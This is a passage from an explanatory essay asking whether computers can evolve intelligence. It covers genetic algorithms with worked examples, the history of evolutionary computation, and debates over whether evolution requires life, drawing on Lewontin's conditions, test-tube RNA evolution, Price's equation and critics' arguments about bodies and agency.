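# Can Computers Evolve Intelligence? Search, Natural Selection and the Objection That Machines Are Not Alive

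## What does it mean to let a computer evolve intelligence?

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which a program generates many candidate solutions to a problem, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of rounds. Engineers have used it since the 1960s, first on airfoils and later on circuit layouts and factory schedules. From the beginning, some have also had a bolder idea: biological evolution produced human intelligence, so perhaps a computer running something like evolution could produce intelligence too. Some people object that only living things evolve and that machines are not alive. A more mathematical question underlies both positions: can any one search method do well on every problem?

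"Intelligence" here means competence at a wide range of tasks, such as proving a theorem, planning a journey, holding a conversation and learning a new game from its rules. The claim that computers could evolve intelligence does not depend on whether a program with that competence would also be conscious.

### Search spaces and scores

Letting a computer evolve intelligence means having it search for an intelligent program. The *search space* is the set of all candidate solutions it could try, such as all programs up to a given length. An *objective function*, usually called a fitness function in work on evolutionary methods, gives each candidate a score. A *search procedure* is a rule that picks the next candidate to try, based on the candidates tried so far and their scores.

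Search spaces are usually far too big to go through one candidate at a time. Melanie Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) gives the example of designing a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, there are about 10^130 chains of length 100. To find a good one, a procedure has to use the scores of candidates it has already tried, and most useful procedures do this by assuming that candidates close to each other tend to have similar scores. For strings of symbols, "close" can mean that the strings differ in few positions.

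An *evolutionary algorithm* is a search procedure that copies high-scoring candidates with changes and repeats. The whole idea fits into one line, which comes from the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation*:

x[t + 1] = s(v(x[t]))

Here x[t] is the population of candidates at step t, v is random variation and s is selection. Applying v to the population and then s to the result gives the population for the next step. This description leaves out details that matter quite a lot.

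### Two generations by hand

The best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm is the genetic algorithm, in which each candidate is a string, often of ones and zeros. Suppose the strings have eight bits and the score is the number of ones. There are only 256 possible strings and the best is obviously 11111111, so this is too easy to be a useful problem, but the steps are easy to follow. Mitchell works through one generation with a population of four. The table adds a second generation, with scores in brackets.

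| | Start | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| | A: 00000110 (2) | E: 10110000 (3) | I: 10111110 (6) |
| | B: 11101110 (6) | F: 01101110 (5) | J: 01100000 (2) |
| | C: 00100000 (1) | G: 00100000 (1) | K: 01101110 (5) |
| | D: 00110100 (3) | H: 01101110 (5) | L: 01101110 (5) |
| Average | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The algorithm starts with four random strings and scores them. It then selects parents with a simulated roulette wheel, on which each string has a slice in proportion to its score. B has half the wheel and C has a twelfth. Four spins pick four parents, and the same string can be picked more than once. In Mitchell's example, the spins pick B and D, then B and C. By chance, A was not picked, although it had a better score than C. The four parents have 16 ones between them, compared with 12 in the original population.

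The next step is recombination, also called crossover. The algorithm cuts B and D after the first bit and swaps the remaining bits, which gives 10110100 and 01101110. Mitchell sets the chance that a pair recombines at 0.7. B and C happen not to recombine, so the algorithm copies them unchanged.

The last step is mutation, in which each bit has a small chance of flipping, here one in a thousand. In the example, the sixth bit of the first offspring and the first bit of the copy of B flip from one to zero, so the total falls from 16 to 14. (At that mutation rate, 32 bits would produce one flip about every thirty generations on average. The example includes two to show the step.) The average score has still risen over the generation, from 3 to 3.5, but the best string, B, has disappeared. The basic algorithm doesn't protect the best string, so many programmers add a rule that carries it forward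 unchanged.

In the second generation, F and H each take up 5/14 of the wheel, E takes up 3/14 and G 1/14. Suppose the spins pick E and F as the first pair, then F and H as the second. Cutting E and F after the fourth bit and swapping the tails gives 10111110 and 01100000. F and H are identical, so swapping their tails changes nothing. No bit mutates this time. The strings now average 4.5 ones, and one of them again has six.

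The rise in the average came entirely from selection. Recombination never changes the number of ones in a pair: E and F had eight between them, and so do I and J. Instead, it gathered more of the ones into a single string. Neither step could produce a string of all ones, because every string in all three populations ends in a zero, so the best possible result was 11111110. A one in the last position has to come from mutation, which takes about 250 generations on average with four strings and a one-in-a-thousand chance per bit.

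In *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*, David Fogel (1994) evolved strings of 100 bits, scoring each string by its number of ones. He used a population of 100, a recombination probability of 0.8 and a mutation probability of 0.01, and the population converged rapidly on strings of all ones. Random guessing would take about 10^30 guesses. Evolution is faster here because a string with 60 ones scores better than a string with 50, so selection can favor partial solutions long before the full answer appears. If the objective function gave one point for 100 ones and nothing for anything else, the algorithm would be no better than random guessing at finding the answer.

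Smaller choices can spoil a run too. Adding 1,000 to every score in the first population leaves the ranking of the strings unchanged, but it cuts B's share of the wheel from 50% to about 25.1% and raises C's from 8% to just under 25%. Selection then has almost no effect, and the population drifts at random. Fogel points out this problem, and selecting by rank instead of raw score is one way to avoid it.

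Counting ones is far from intelligence, but a string can also encode behaviour. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, describes how Robert Axelrod of the University of Michigan did this for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Axelrod's strategies, each move depended on the previous three turns, which can go in 64 different ways. Each string had one letter for the move to make in each case, plus six letters to get the game started. That makes 2^70 possible strategies, roughly 10^21. The computer can no longer find the score by reading the string; it has to play the strategy against opponents. Programs in general also have to be run to be scored, and this takes most of the computing time.

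### Gradient descent

People often say that AI "has evolved", and usually they only mean that it has changed. Developers did not produce today's leading AI systems by the method above. They trained them by *gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, in which the training program adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. (A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, and those numbers are its parameters.)

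A very simple "network" might have one parameter, w, and an error of (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope of the error is −6, so the error falls as w rises. Moving w downhill by a tenth of the slope takes it to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step takes w to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer and closer to 3. A real network can have billions of parameters, and a method called backpropagation calculates the slopes for all of them together.

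Gradient descent has no population and no competition between candidates. It calculates each change from a slope instead of mutating blindly, which saves a great deal of work when a slope exists. The bit strings have no slope, because a bit is either one or zero and can't be increased slightly. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each candidate, so it can work on problems where gradient descent can't, but it discards most of what it tries.

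In 1994 Fogel thought that evolution was on balance better than gradient methods for hard problems, since gradient methods often coped badly with noise and settled on solutions that were only the best among similar ones. Over the next three decades, however, gradient methods prevailed for neural networks. Some recent systems use evolutionary methods for part of their work, but the leading models gained most of their abilities from gradient descent.

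### From Turing to Hillis

Writers began to apply Darwin's theory to machines in the 1860s, almost as soon as he had published it. The mathematician Alan Turing turned the idea into a proposal about search in a 1948 report. He suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search, including "genetical or evolutionary search", a search for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion.

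Two years later he had a practical reason for taking it up. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how anyone could write a program good enough to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate could finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be fairly simple, and then educating it.

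Nobody would get the child program right the first time, so the experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages and because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

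The two processes in that last correspondence are very different. An experimenter who judges which machines to keep is practising *artificial selection*, as pigeon breeders do. In *natural selection*, variants spread because they leave more copies, without anyone choosing them. Turing's shortcut depends on the experimenter's choices, so it requires artificial selection.

In 1958 R. M. Friedberg published an account of the first serious attempt to have a machine find programs by trial and reward. His learning machine wrote 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. A typical task was to take two bits and report whether both were ones. The machine generated a random program and ran it, and each success made the same instructions more likely to appear again in the same places. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure random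 trial would have.

Part of the trouble was deciding which instructions deserved credit. An instruction is rarely good or bad by itself; it is useful in combination with certain others, and rewarding each one separately misses this. The other part was that almost all programs fail completely. Changing one instruction usually turns one failure into another, so, as in the 100-bit problem without partial credit, the score can't be used to tell which changes bring the program closer to working.

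In a sequel, *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) revised the earlier system until it did only a little worse than chance. They compared it with machines that lacked the scoring mechanism and concluded that grading individual instructions can help. That conclusion is generous, because the revisions largely made the search take bigger and more random steps, which would move any poor procedure closer to chance, and a learning mechanism ought to beat chance before it gets much credit. They did better when they split a problem into parts and took the parts in order of difficulty, because this reduces the number of programs that must be tried. If one random program in 300,000 does the first half of a task and one in 300,000 does the second half, finding both together takes around 90 billion tries, while finding one and then the other takes about 600,000.

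Lawrence Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) proposed a more workable scheme in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, and openly presented it as a route to artificial intelligence. They evolved finite-state machines. Each machine has a fixed list of internal states and a table that gives, for each state and incoming symbol, the symbol to output and the next state. A random mutation of a parent machine produced an offspring, both ran on the data so far, and the one with the higher score became the next parent.

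In their 1966 book, Fogel, Owens and Walsh treated intelligent behaviour as the ability to predict one's surroundings and use the predictions to respond in ways that suit a given goal. Their experiments therefore asked machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence, such as 101110011101 repeated over and over. Three parent machines produced three offspring, and the best three of the six survived. Today's language models also start by learning to predict what comes next in a sequence, so the task looks well chosen in hindsight, though these models learn by gradient descent.

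John Holland, at the University of Michigan, wanted a general theory of adaptation more than solutions to particular problems, and he developed the genetic algorithm as part of that work in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Mitchell, his major innovation was to use a population of candidates that exchange parts, where earlier schemes had relied on mutation alone. His 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, sold about 2,500 copies before its reissue and had few readers outside a small circle until the late 1980s.

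By then computers had become fast enough for more lifelike tasks. *The Genesys System* describes simulated ants that had to follow a crooked, broken trail of black squares on a grid. The first ants had random control programs and could not follow a trail. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the population could follow one almost perfectly. John Koza, whose book *Genetic Programming* appeared in 1992, went on to evolve whole computer programs. *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* (Koza, 2008) describes the method as breeding a population of programs over many generations by recombining and mutating them and by duplicating and deleting their parts.

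The Genesys ants ran on a Connection Machine with 16,000 processors, which the engineer W. Daniel Hillis had designed. Hillis also ran his own evolutionary experiments, in which solutions competed with "parasites", test cases that evolved to expose the solutions' faults. In *Evolving an intelligence with the use of computers*, an interview recorded in October 2016, he says that he could now use millions of times more computing power than he had then, and that he thinks it is possible to evolve an intelligence with parasites and several kinds of adaptation working together. He also says that nobody has done it, and that he doesn't know whether a factor of a million is enough. His earlier estimate was off by about that much, and he allows that this one may be too. His view is an expert's hunch, and it predates large language models.

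### Three readings of the claim

Turing, Koza and Hillis could all be said to believe that computers can evolve intelligence, but this claim can mean at least three things, and each meaning depends on quite different facts.

On the *breeding* reading, people set the goal and a program searches for something that meets it. Nearly all the work from 1958 to 1992 was like this. *A genetic programming tutorial* lists five things the user has to specify before a run: the inputs and constants that programs may use, the basic functions, the measure of fitness, the settings for the run, and the rule for stopping and reading off the result.

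Breeding computer programs can produce intelligence only if the search space contains an intelligent program, which is hard to deny for anyone who thinks a computer could be intelligent at all. It also takes enough computing power. A harder requirement is an objective function that rises with general competence, gives partial credit at every stage, and cannot be satisfied by a narrow trick. An objective function is easy to write when it only has to count ones or measure how far an ant gets along a trail. Wide competence has no such formula, and a large collection of varied tests is probably the nearest thing to one. The process does not have to be evolution in the biologist's sense, since the search would run the same way under another name if only living things could evolve.

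On the *self-copying* reading, nobody scores the programs. They copy themselves inside a computer, with occasional errors, and compete for memory or processor time. Biologists and computer scientists call them digital organisms. A variant's *fitness* is the number of copies it can be expected to leave, which depends on the program and its surroundings rather than on a score that a breeder assigns. For intelligence to evolve this way, the programs must satisfy the conditions for natural selection, and being more intelligent must help a program leave more copies. The second condition could easily fail. If processor time is the only scarce resource, a short, stupid program that copies itself quickly may well crowd out a long, clever one.

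The *hands-off* reading is the most ambitious. It is the prediction that if we start the process and leave it alone, intelligence will eventually appear. This requires everything the self-copying reading requires and much more. The process has to keep producing new and more complex forms, and intelligence has to be a likely result. The starting environment has to be rich enough to favour intelligence, since nobody will enrich it later. All this has to happen within a feasible amount of computation.

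The usual argument for the hands-off reading is that evolution has already produced intelligence once. In her 1995 article, Mitchell wrote that the simple rules of variation and selection are responsible, in large part, for the complexity of the living world, "including human intelligence". In her book the following year, she wrote more cautiously that the rules "are thought to be responsible", and left out the mention of human intelligence. Even the stronger wording only establishes that evolution can lead to intelligence, not how often it would do so if it ran again, which anyone planning to start the process and wait would need to know.

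## Does evolution require living things?

The self-copying and hands-off readings both assume that programs can evolve in the biologist's sense. Many people reject that assumption, arguing that only living things evolve, computers are not alive, and so computers cannot evolve. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. A critic has to show that one of the premises is false, or that nobody has a good reason to believe it.

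The first premise is easy to confuse with a weaker one, that all living things evolve. Biologists have a great deal of evidence for the weaker premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. All birds hatch from eggs, for example, but so do crocodiles, which are not birds. Evidence about finches and bacteria can't show that only living things evolve. That would require studying non-living things or having a theory of why evolution needs life.

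*The essence of life* points out that Darwinian evolution happens to a lineage, when descendants come to differ from their ancestors, and never to an individual. A single laptop does not evolve, and neither does a single rabbit. To ask whether computers can evolve is to ask whether a population of machines or programs can change in the way a population of rabbits can.

### Defining life by evolution

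One way to argue that only living things can evolve is to build evolution into the definition of life. In 1994 a panel of scientists convened by NASA suggested that life is a "self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", according to *Q&A*, an article on synthetic biology. Many people credit the definition to the biochemist Gerald Joyce, and *On the Free Energy That Drove Primordial Anabolism* describes it as the most successful attempt so far to define life. The same article reports that Jack Szostak, who studies how life began, sees the start of life and the start of Darwinian evolution as essentially one event.

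If we follow Szostak and treat evolution as the mark of life, then only living things evolve, because whatever evolves counts as alive. But to know that no program is alive, we would first have to find out whether programs evolve, which is what the argument was supposed to settle. The second premise, that no program is alive, now restates the conclusion, so the argument is circular. If someone showed that programs do evolve, this definition would require us to call them alive.

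The panel's full wording avoids the circularity by also requiring a living thing to be a chemical system. A program is not a chemical system, so it is not alive. But this leaves the first premise unsupported again, since something could fail to be alive because it isn't chemical and still be capable of Darwinian evolution. (Leslie Mullen's introduction to an interview with Joyce for NASA's astrobiology programme gives the working definition without the word "chemical".) For doubtful cases, Joyce (2012), in *Bit by Bit*, recommends counting the "bits" of heritable information. A self-copying program has many, although Joyce was writing about chemistry.

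The philosopher Margaret Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, reaches the second premise without relying on evolution. She lists the properties people usually associate with life, such as growth, reproduction and responsiveness, and considers whether a creature that exists only in a computer could have them. Most are abstract enough that a program arguably could have them. The obvious exception is metabolism, and she distinguishes three senses of the word.

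In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist. A running program passes this test, since it ceases to exist when the power is cut. In a stronger sense, each individual has its own supply of energy and spends it on its activities. Grey Walter's mechanical "tortoises" of around 1950 passed this test because they crawled about the floor and went back to recharge their batteries. A simulated animal with a number labelled "energy" does not pass, because the number is not energy. Biologists use a still stronger sense, in which a living body uses matter and energy to build and maintain itself through many interlocking chemical processes. The tortoises did not do this and no program does, so Boden concludes that life inside a computer is impossible.

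This is a good argument for the second premise, but it doesn't support the first. Boden herself describes the strings of code in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, as able to mate, compete and evolve, and denies only that they are alive. She also sees problems with making evolution part of the definition of life. A breeding population that had stopped evolving would no longer count as living, and creationism would be self-contradictory instead of merely false. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose theory she discusses, leave both reproduction and evolution out of their definition. In their view, a cell is alive because it continually produces its own parts and boundary, and the first cells may have been unable to reproduce, in which case life existed before evolution.

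None of these definitions gives the argument much support. *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* reports the philosopher Edouard Machery's view that different fields want different definitions and that nothing can decide between them. Astrobiologists prefer a biochemical definition because it is practical, while researchers who hope to make life in other materials want a functional one. Carol Cleland and Christopher Chyba doubt that anyone can give a universal definition without a mature theory of biology. *Q&A*, which defends the NASA panel's definition, admits that its author and his colleagues would instantly revise it if they met talking aliens that had never evolved. Because they would change the definition to fit a counterexample, it can't show that no counterexamples exist.

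### Lewontin's three conditions

It is more useful to ask what natural selection needs in order to work. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave an answer that, according to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, is perhaps the one people cite most. It has three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
2. Differences in reproduction: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
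3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in this respect, so that prolific parents tend to have prolific offspring.

The conditions do not require cells, DNA or metabolism. Lewontin himself pointed out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture, and that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve". The individuals don't even have to compete for anything scarce. Natural selection occurs even when two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, as long as one divides faster than the other.

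In a 1985 restatement, Lewontin called the conditions "necessary as well as sufficient". *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter, recommends reading his summary as a claim that if a population meets the conditions, it can be expected to evolve. Whether any population of programs meets them is then a factual question.

Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett go further and conclude that the process does not depend on its material. Dawkins distinguishes replicators, such as genes, from the vehicles that carry them, such as animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* also covers "interactor", the philosopher David Hull's word for an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment, causing some replicators to spread faster than others. In a computer, a stretch of code could be the replicator and the running program the interactor. Dennett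 describes natural selection as an algorithm and compares it to long division, which works equally well in pencil or ink. They are right unless evolution needs something that is missing from Lewontin's list and that only living things have.

The conditions are easy to try out on programs. Suppose a computer's memory holds equal numbers of two variants. In each round, a slow program leaves 1.0 copies on average and a fast program leaves 1.1. Without anyone scoring the programs or choosing between them, the fast variant leads by 1.1 to 1 after one round, 1.21 to 1 after two, and 1.1^n to 1 after n rounds, which is 2.6 to 1 after 10 rounds and about 117 to 1 after 50. If memory runs short and the computer deletes programs at random, both variants shrink by the same proportion on average, so the deletions don't change the ratio on average.

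Heredity is easy to overlook here because computers copy so reliably. Suppose instead that every copy has an even chance of being fast or slow, whichever variant made it. Fast programs still leave 10% more copies, but half of those copies are slow, so after 50 rounds the ratio of fast to slow programs is still 1 to 1. The table adds two cases between reliable copying and no heredity.

| Copies that come out as the other variant | Fast to slow after 50 rounds | Fast to slow in the long run |
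|---|---|---|
| None | 117 to 1 | keeps rising |
| 1% | 8.6 to 1 | 9.1 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

One bad copy in a hundred is enough to stop the fast variant at about 90% of the population.

### Evolution in a test tube

In 1970 Lewontin complained that biologists readily accepted natural selection among molecules, cells and whole populations with almost no direct evidence. For molecules, he did report some recent experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues.

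Spiegelman's team mixed the four building blocks of RNA with Qβ replicase, a viral enzyme that copies RNA. The tube contained no cells, but adding a single RNA molecule as a template was enough to start the copying. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the resulting mutants were copied faster than the original and took over. When one building block was scarce, a mutant that coped better with the shortage became more common. Another mutant resisted a chemical that slows RNA production. Without the chemical, both this mutant and the original doubled every minute, but with it the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. If the two started in equal numbers with enough raw material, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 200 to 1 after half an hour with the chemical.

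In the best-known of these experiments, published in 1967, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman repeatedly moved a little of the mixture into a fresh tube, allowing less and less time for copying. Molecules that were copied quickly were the most likely to be in the next sample. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length. It had started as the complete genome of a virus, but genes for infecting bacteria gave it no advantage in a tube with a ready supply of enzyme, and shorter molecules take less time to copy. Natural selection had clearly taken place, and it had made the molecules simpler.

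Prions are misfolded proteins that have no genes but cause normal proteins of the same kind to misfold. Strains seem to differ in how they fold. In 2010 a group led by Charles Weissmann reported moving prions from brain tissue into cultured cells. Variants that did well in the cells took over, and when the researchers returned the prions to brains, variants that did well there took over again. The drug swainsonine favoured a resistant strain, which lost ground to the susceptible one without the drug.

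Defenders of the first premise can reply that both cases depend on life. The enzyme came from a virus that grows in bacteria, and prions multiply inside living cells. But it was the RNA and the proteins that evolved, and neither is alive. If the premise becomes "only living things, and things they support, can evolve", it no longer excludes computers, which people build and power.

The premise also makes it harder to explain how life began. Lewontin outlines a theory by the biochemist Alexander Oparin, in which droplets of large molecules took in material, grew, and divided or broke up. Droplets with a more stable or faster-growing composition replaced the others. The details are speculative, but in any account of this kind, selection begins before there are organisms. Someone who thinks that only living things can evolve must explain the first cells without evolution.

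### Who does the copying?

Critics with stronger objections accept that non-living things can evolve but argue that computers lack something else. The geneticist Walter Bodmer (2022), in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, agrees that any replicating system will undergo natural selection if it can produce heritable variants that differ in how well they replicate. He recalls a meeting at which Joshua Lederberg, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans, but he thinks this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate "completely without human intervention" and keep getting better at it. He doesn't think self-improvement is enough, because a program can improve itself without replicating.

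Computer hardware does not reproduce. Factories build it from engineers' designs, and a laptop with a faulty key does not pass the fault on to other laptops. A program, however, can be copied with a single instruction, which it can issue itself. Once someone starts a run of self-copying programs, the programs make each copy without human help.

Bodmer's own account of what replicating systems need does not rule out outside help. He could object that people had to build the computer and keep it running, but a rule against such help would exclude too much. Viruses can't replicate without the machinery of a cell, and Bodmer himself uses an engineered virus to illustrate how dangerous the ability to reproduce can be. Maize depends on farmers to sow it, because its kernels stay on the cob inside the husk, yet it has evolved a great deal in their fields. Selection depends on variants being copied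 at different rates, whoever supplies the machinery.

Full independence does matter for the claim Bodmer was answering. To succeed humans and carry on without us, machines would have to make new hardware as well as copy software. That means running mines, chip factories and power stations, and no machines can do all of this without people.

Piero Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, gives people an even larger role. When a machine improves on earlier models, he says, it did not evolve, but "WE evolved it". He would not say that computers evolve until machines survive and build other machines without human intervention. His view that people do the evolving is a fair description of most technical progress, since a new computer is usually better than the last one because engineers designed the improvements.

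Scaruffi's wording is a worse description of breeding computer programs. The programmer chooses the score but not the individual changes, and may not understand the program that comes out. Pigeon breeders are in much the same position. We can say that breeders evolved the fantail pigeon, but it is equally true that the pigeons evolved, through inheritance and selection over many generations. Crediting the breeder, as Scaruffi does, doesn't change what happened to the birds. He isn't entirely sure of his wording himself, and mentions a counter-argument that technologies evolve and use people to do it.

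The NASA panel had a similar independence in mind when it called life "self-sustaining". *Q&A* explains that living things may eat but must not need an intelligent being, such as a gardener or keeper, to feed them. Programs fail this test because people provide their electricity and memory. That is another reason to deny that they are alive, but the panel listed this requirement separately from Darwinian evolution.

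### How faithful does copying have to be?

Even if programs can evolve, they might not evolve very far. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, takes issue with a claim that there will be selection pressure wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He wants to know how much pressure, and for this he uses Price's equation. In its simplest form it is:

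change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Relative fitness is the number of copies a variant leaves divided by the population average. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, so it is small if either hardly varies.

In the example with two programs, the characteristic is 1 for a fast program and 0 for a slow one, so its average is the fast variant's share of the population. With equal numbers of each, the average program leaves 1.05 copies, and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 / 1.05, or about 0.024. The fast share rises from 50% to 52.4% in the first round, a ratio of 1.1 fast programs to every slow one. The simple equation assumes that copies resemble their parents. If copies are fast or slow at random, the equation needs a correction term, which here cancels the whole gain.

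Corporations are Yudkowsky's example of weak heredity. They compete, some produce spin-offs, and some fail. But much of a company's character comes from the people at the top, and a spin-off can't copy the chief executive. If a company no longer resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection can accumulate changes over only about four generations. DNA is copied far more accurately, with an error rate of about one in a hundred million per base per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can therefore last long enough to spread through a population, which takes 768 generations in his example, and then another gene that depends on it can arise. Stars have no heredity at all. We are more likely to see long-burning stars, but they don't pass their longevity on to other stars.

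Copying can also be too reliable. Yudkowsky considers microscopic machines that copy themselves from instructions encrypted so that changing a single bit scrambles everything. The copies are either exact or useless, which leaves almost no variation for selection to work with. An assembly fault might still pass from one machine to the next, but if it only cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, it would hardly spread. The machines might also run out of material after a few generations, and selection would then nearly stop unless many of them kept dying and making room for new ones.

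He ends by listing what evolution needs to produce complex adaptations. The list is close to Lewontin's, with quantities added. Characteristics and reproduction must both vary substantially, and the two must stay correlated. Heredity must be accurate over long periods, a significant part of the population must be newly born, and all this must continue for many rounds.

Computer hardware does badly by these standards. Computers, like corporations, change mainly because people make large, intelligent changes to them, and market selection adds only a little. Yudkowsky estimates that human designers contribute thousands of bits of information to a corporation's complex features, while selection by bankruptcy contributes a handful. This argument is a more exact version of Scaruffi's complaint.

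Programs do much better, because computers can copy them exactly through any number of generations, a generation can take a fraction of a second, and a programmer can set whatever error rate seems useful. For much the same reasons, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay was more worried about evolution in the software of such machines than in their hardware. The main difficulty is getting useful variation. Most random changes to an ordinary program break it, as Friedberg found, so ordinary software is somewhat like those encrypted instructions. Anyone who wants programs to evolve has to write them in a language in which a fair number of mutants still run.

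Another reader pointed out that selection can have serious effects without building anything complex. Suppose each machine in a self-copying population has a circuit that stops it from copying, and one machine produces offspring with a broken circuit. Its descendants could multiply without limit after a single mutation.

### Bodies and needs

The remaining objections are mostly about what an evolving program could become. Ben Medlock, who co-founded the company behind the SwiftKey keyboard app, argued in 2017 that machines lack bodies. Mind Matters' *SwiftKey Co-founder* quotes his view that long before conscious beings existed, cells were reading data from their environment and working together to form robust agents. In his view, people can draw on this inheritance when they learn something new, while an AI algorithm starts from scratch each time. The claim about AI is out of date, since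 developers now often start with a model already trained on a very large amount of general material.

It isn't obvious that a body would help. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that choosing actions in physical space is not different in principle from choosing them in a more abstract space, such as language. It is also unclear what counts as a body. By Boden's standard, even a robot doesn't have one, because it does not build and maintain itself.

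Mind Matters, whose publisher promotes the idea of human exceptionalism, adds that machines, "not being alive, don't want anything", whereas even bacteria have an incentive not to starve. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) develop this idea in much more detail in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. An organism continually rebuilds the parts and processes that keep it going, so things can be good or bad for it. This gives it goals, and having goals means that it meets opportunities and obstacles, which they call affordances. They think general intelligence depends on being able to find new affordances.

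One of their examples is an engine block. Its purpose is to drive a car, but people can also use it as a paperweight or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Nobody could list all its possible uses in advance or deduce one use from another. An algorithm, they argue, works only with the objects, properties and relations that are, at least implicitly, in its starting description. It can combine these in a vast number of ways but can never add new ones. They conclude that no algorithm can have true general intelligence, and that evolution in a computer can never be truly open-ended.

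The weak step in Roli and colleagues' argument is the inference that no algorithm can find uses that nobody can list. A programmer doesn't have to list them. A sufficiently detailed simulation of hard and brittle objects would allow a coconut to break on an engine block, and a search could find this use even if the programmer had never thought of it. Roli and colleagues would say that the use was already implicit in the simulation. But in that sense, everything a crow can do with a stick may be implicit in the physics of crows and sticks, so they need another reason to think the crow is doing something no algorithm could.

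They also argue that a robot looking for a way to open the coconut would get no sign of progress until it succeeded, so it would have to rely on luck. This is a real difficulty, as in the 100-bit problem without partial credit, but it applies to any searcher that gets no partial credit, alive or not.

Their point about goals is better. They accept that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) can find patterns that nobody specified, but argue that its designers still choose what the training rewards. Jaeger (2023) returns to this point in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that living systems can set their own goals because they make themselves, whereas algorithms cannot. He was still defending a fundamental difference between organisms and machines in July 2026, on the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), where he discussed the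 ability to judge which problems are relevant.

Critics have not always answered the strongest part of the argument. Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. One reply in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* is that language models have plenty of such history in the parameters they learned in training. This is partly right, since two models with different parameters can respond differently to the same question. But it treats the history only as memory, and Roli and colleagues are talking about a system that, unlike a language model, has to keep rebuilding itself to go on existing.

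Needs might be a product of evolution rather than a requirement for it. Bacteria that moved towards food presumably left more descendants than bacteria that did nothing, which could explain why bacteria now behave as if they want to eat. A program that had to obtain processor time in order to copy itself would be under similar pressure. Roli and colleagues argue instead that agency is a precondition for open-ended evolution, the kind that keeps producing new and more complex forms. As evidence, they point out that digital organisms have so far tended to get stuck at a certain level of complexity. Agency can't be necessary for all evolution, because Spiegelman's RNA evolved without having goals or maintaining itself, but it could still be necessary for the open-ended kind.

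They also concede that powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities" may be possible, and that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by observing what it does. Their definition of general intelligence includes choosing one's own goals. If intelligence only means competence at a wide range of tasks, their argument does not rule out breeding it, because people set the goals in breeding.

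The original argument fails, even though computers are probably not alive. Bodmer is right that hardware does not replicate by itself, and Scaruffi is right that people have designed most of the improvements in machines, but neither fact prevents programs from evolving. Programs do have to meet Yudkowsky's requirements, and they can if enough of their mutations are harmless or useful. The objection about bodies and needs is mainly about intelligence, so someone could accept it completely and still agree that programs evolve.

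## Is evolution inside a computer real or only simulated?

Someone can accept that non-living things evolve, as Spiegelman's RNA did, and still doubt that anything evolves in a computer. They could argue that the RNA was physically present in a test tube, whereas nothing evolves when programmers simulate evolution, just as nothing gets wet when meteorologists simulate a storm.

A simulated storm is not a real storm, because a storm consists of moving air and water, and the computer contains only numbers that stand for them. But a program that sorts a list of names really does sort them, and a chess program that checkmates someone has really won. Sorting means putting things in order, whatever the things are. Evolution looks more like sorting than like a storm, since Lewontin's conditions are variation, reproduction and heredity, and they specify no material. But something must actually reproduce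 to meet these conditions, and a description of reproduction is not enough.

### Simulation and realization

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee put the objection more carefully in the late 1980s. He distinguished a *simulation*, in which symbols stand for the parts of a process, from a *realization*, which carries out the process in some material. Making a simulation more accurate never turns it into a realization. A flight simulator can match an airliner down to the last dial without leaving the ground, while a paper dart can fly despite being a poor model of an airliner.

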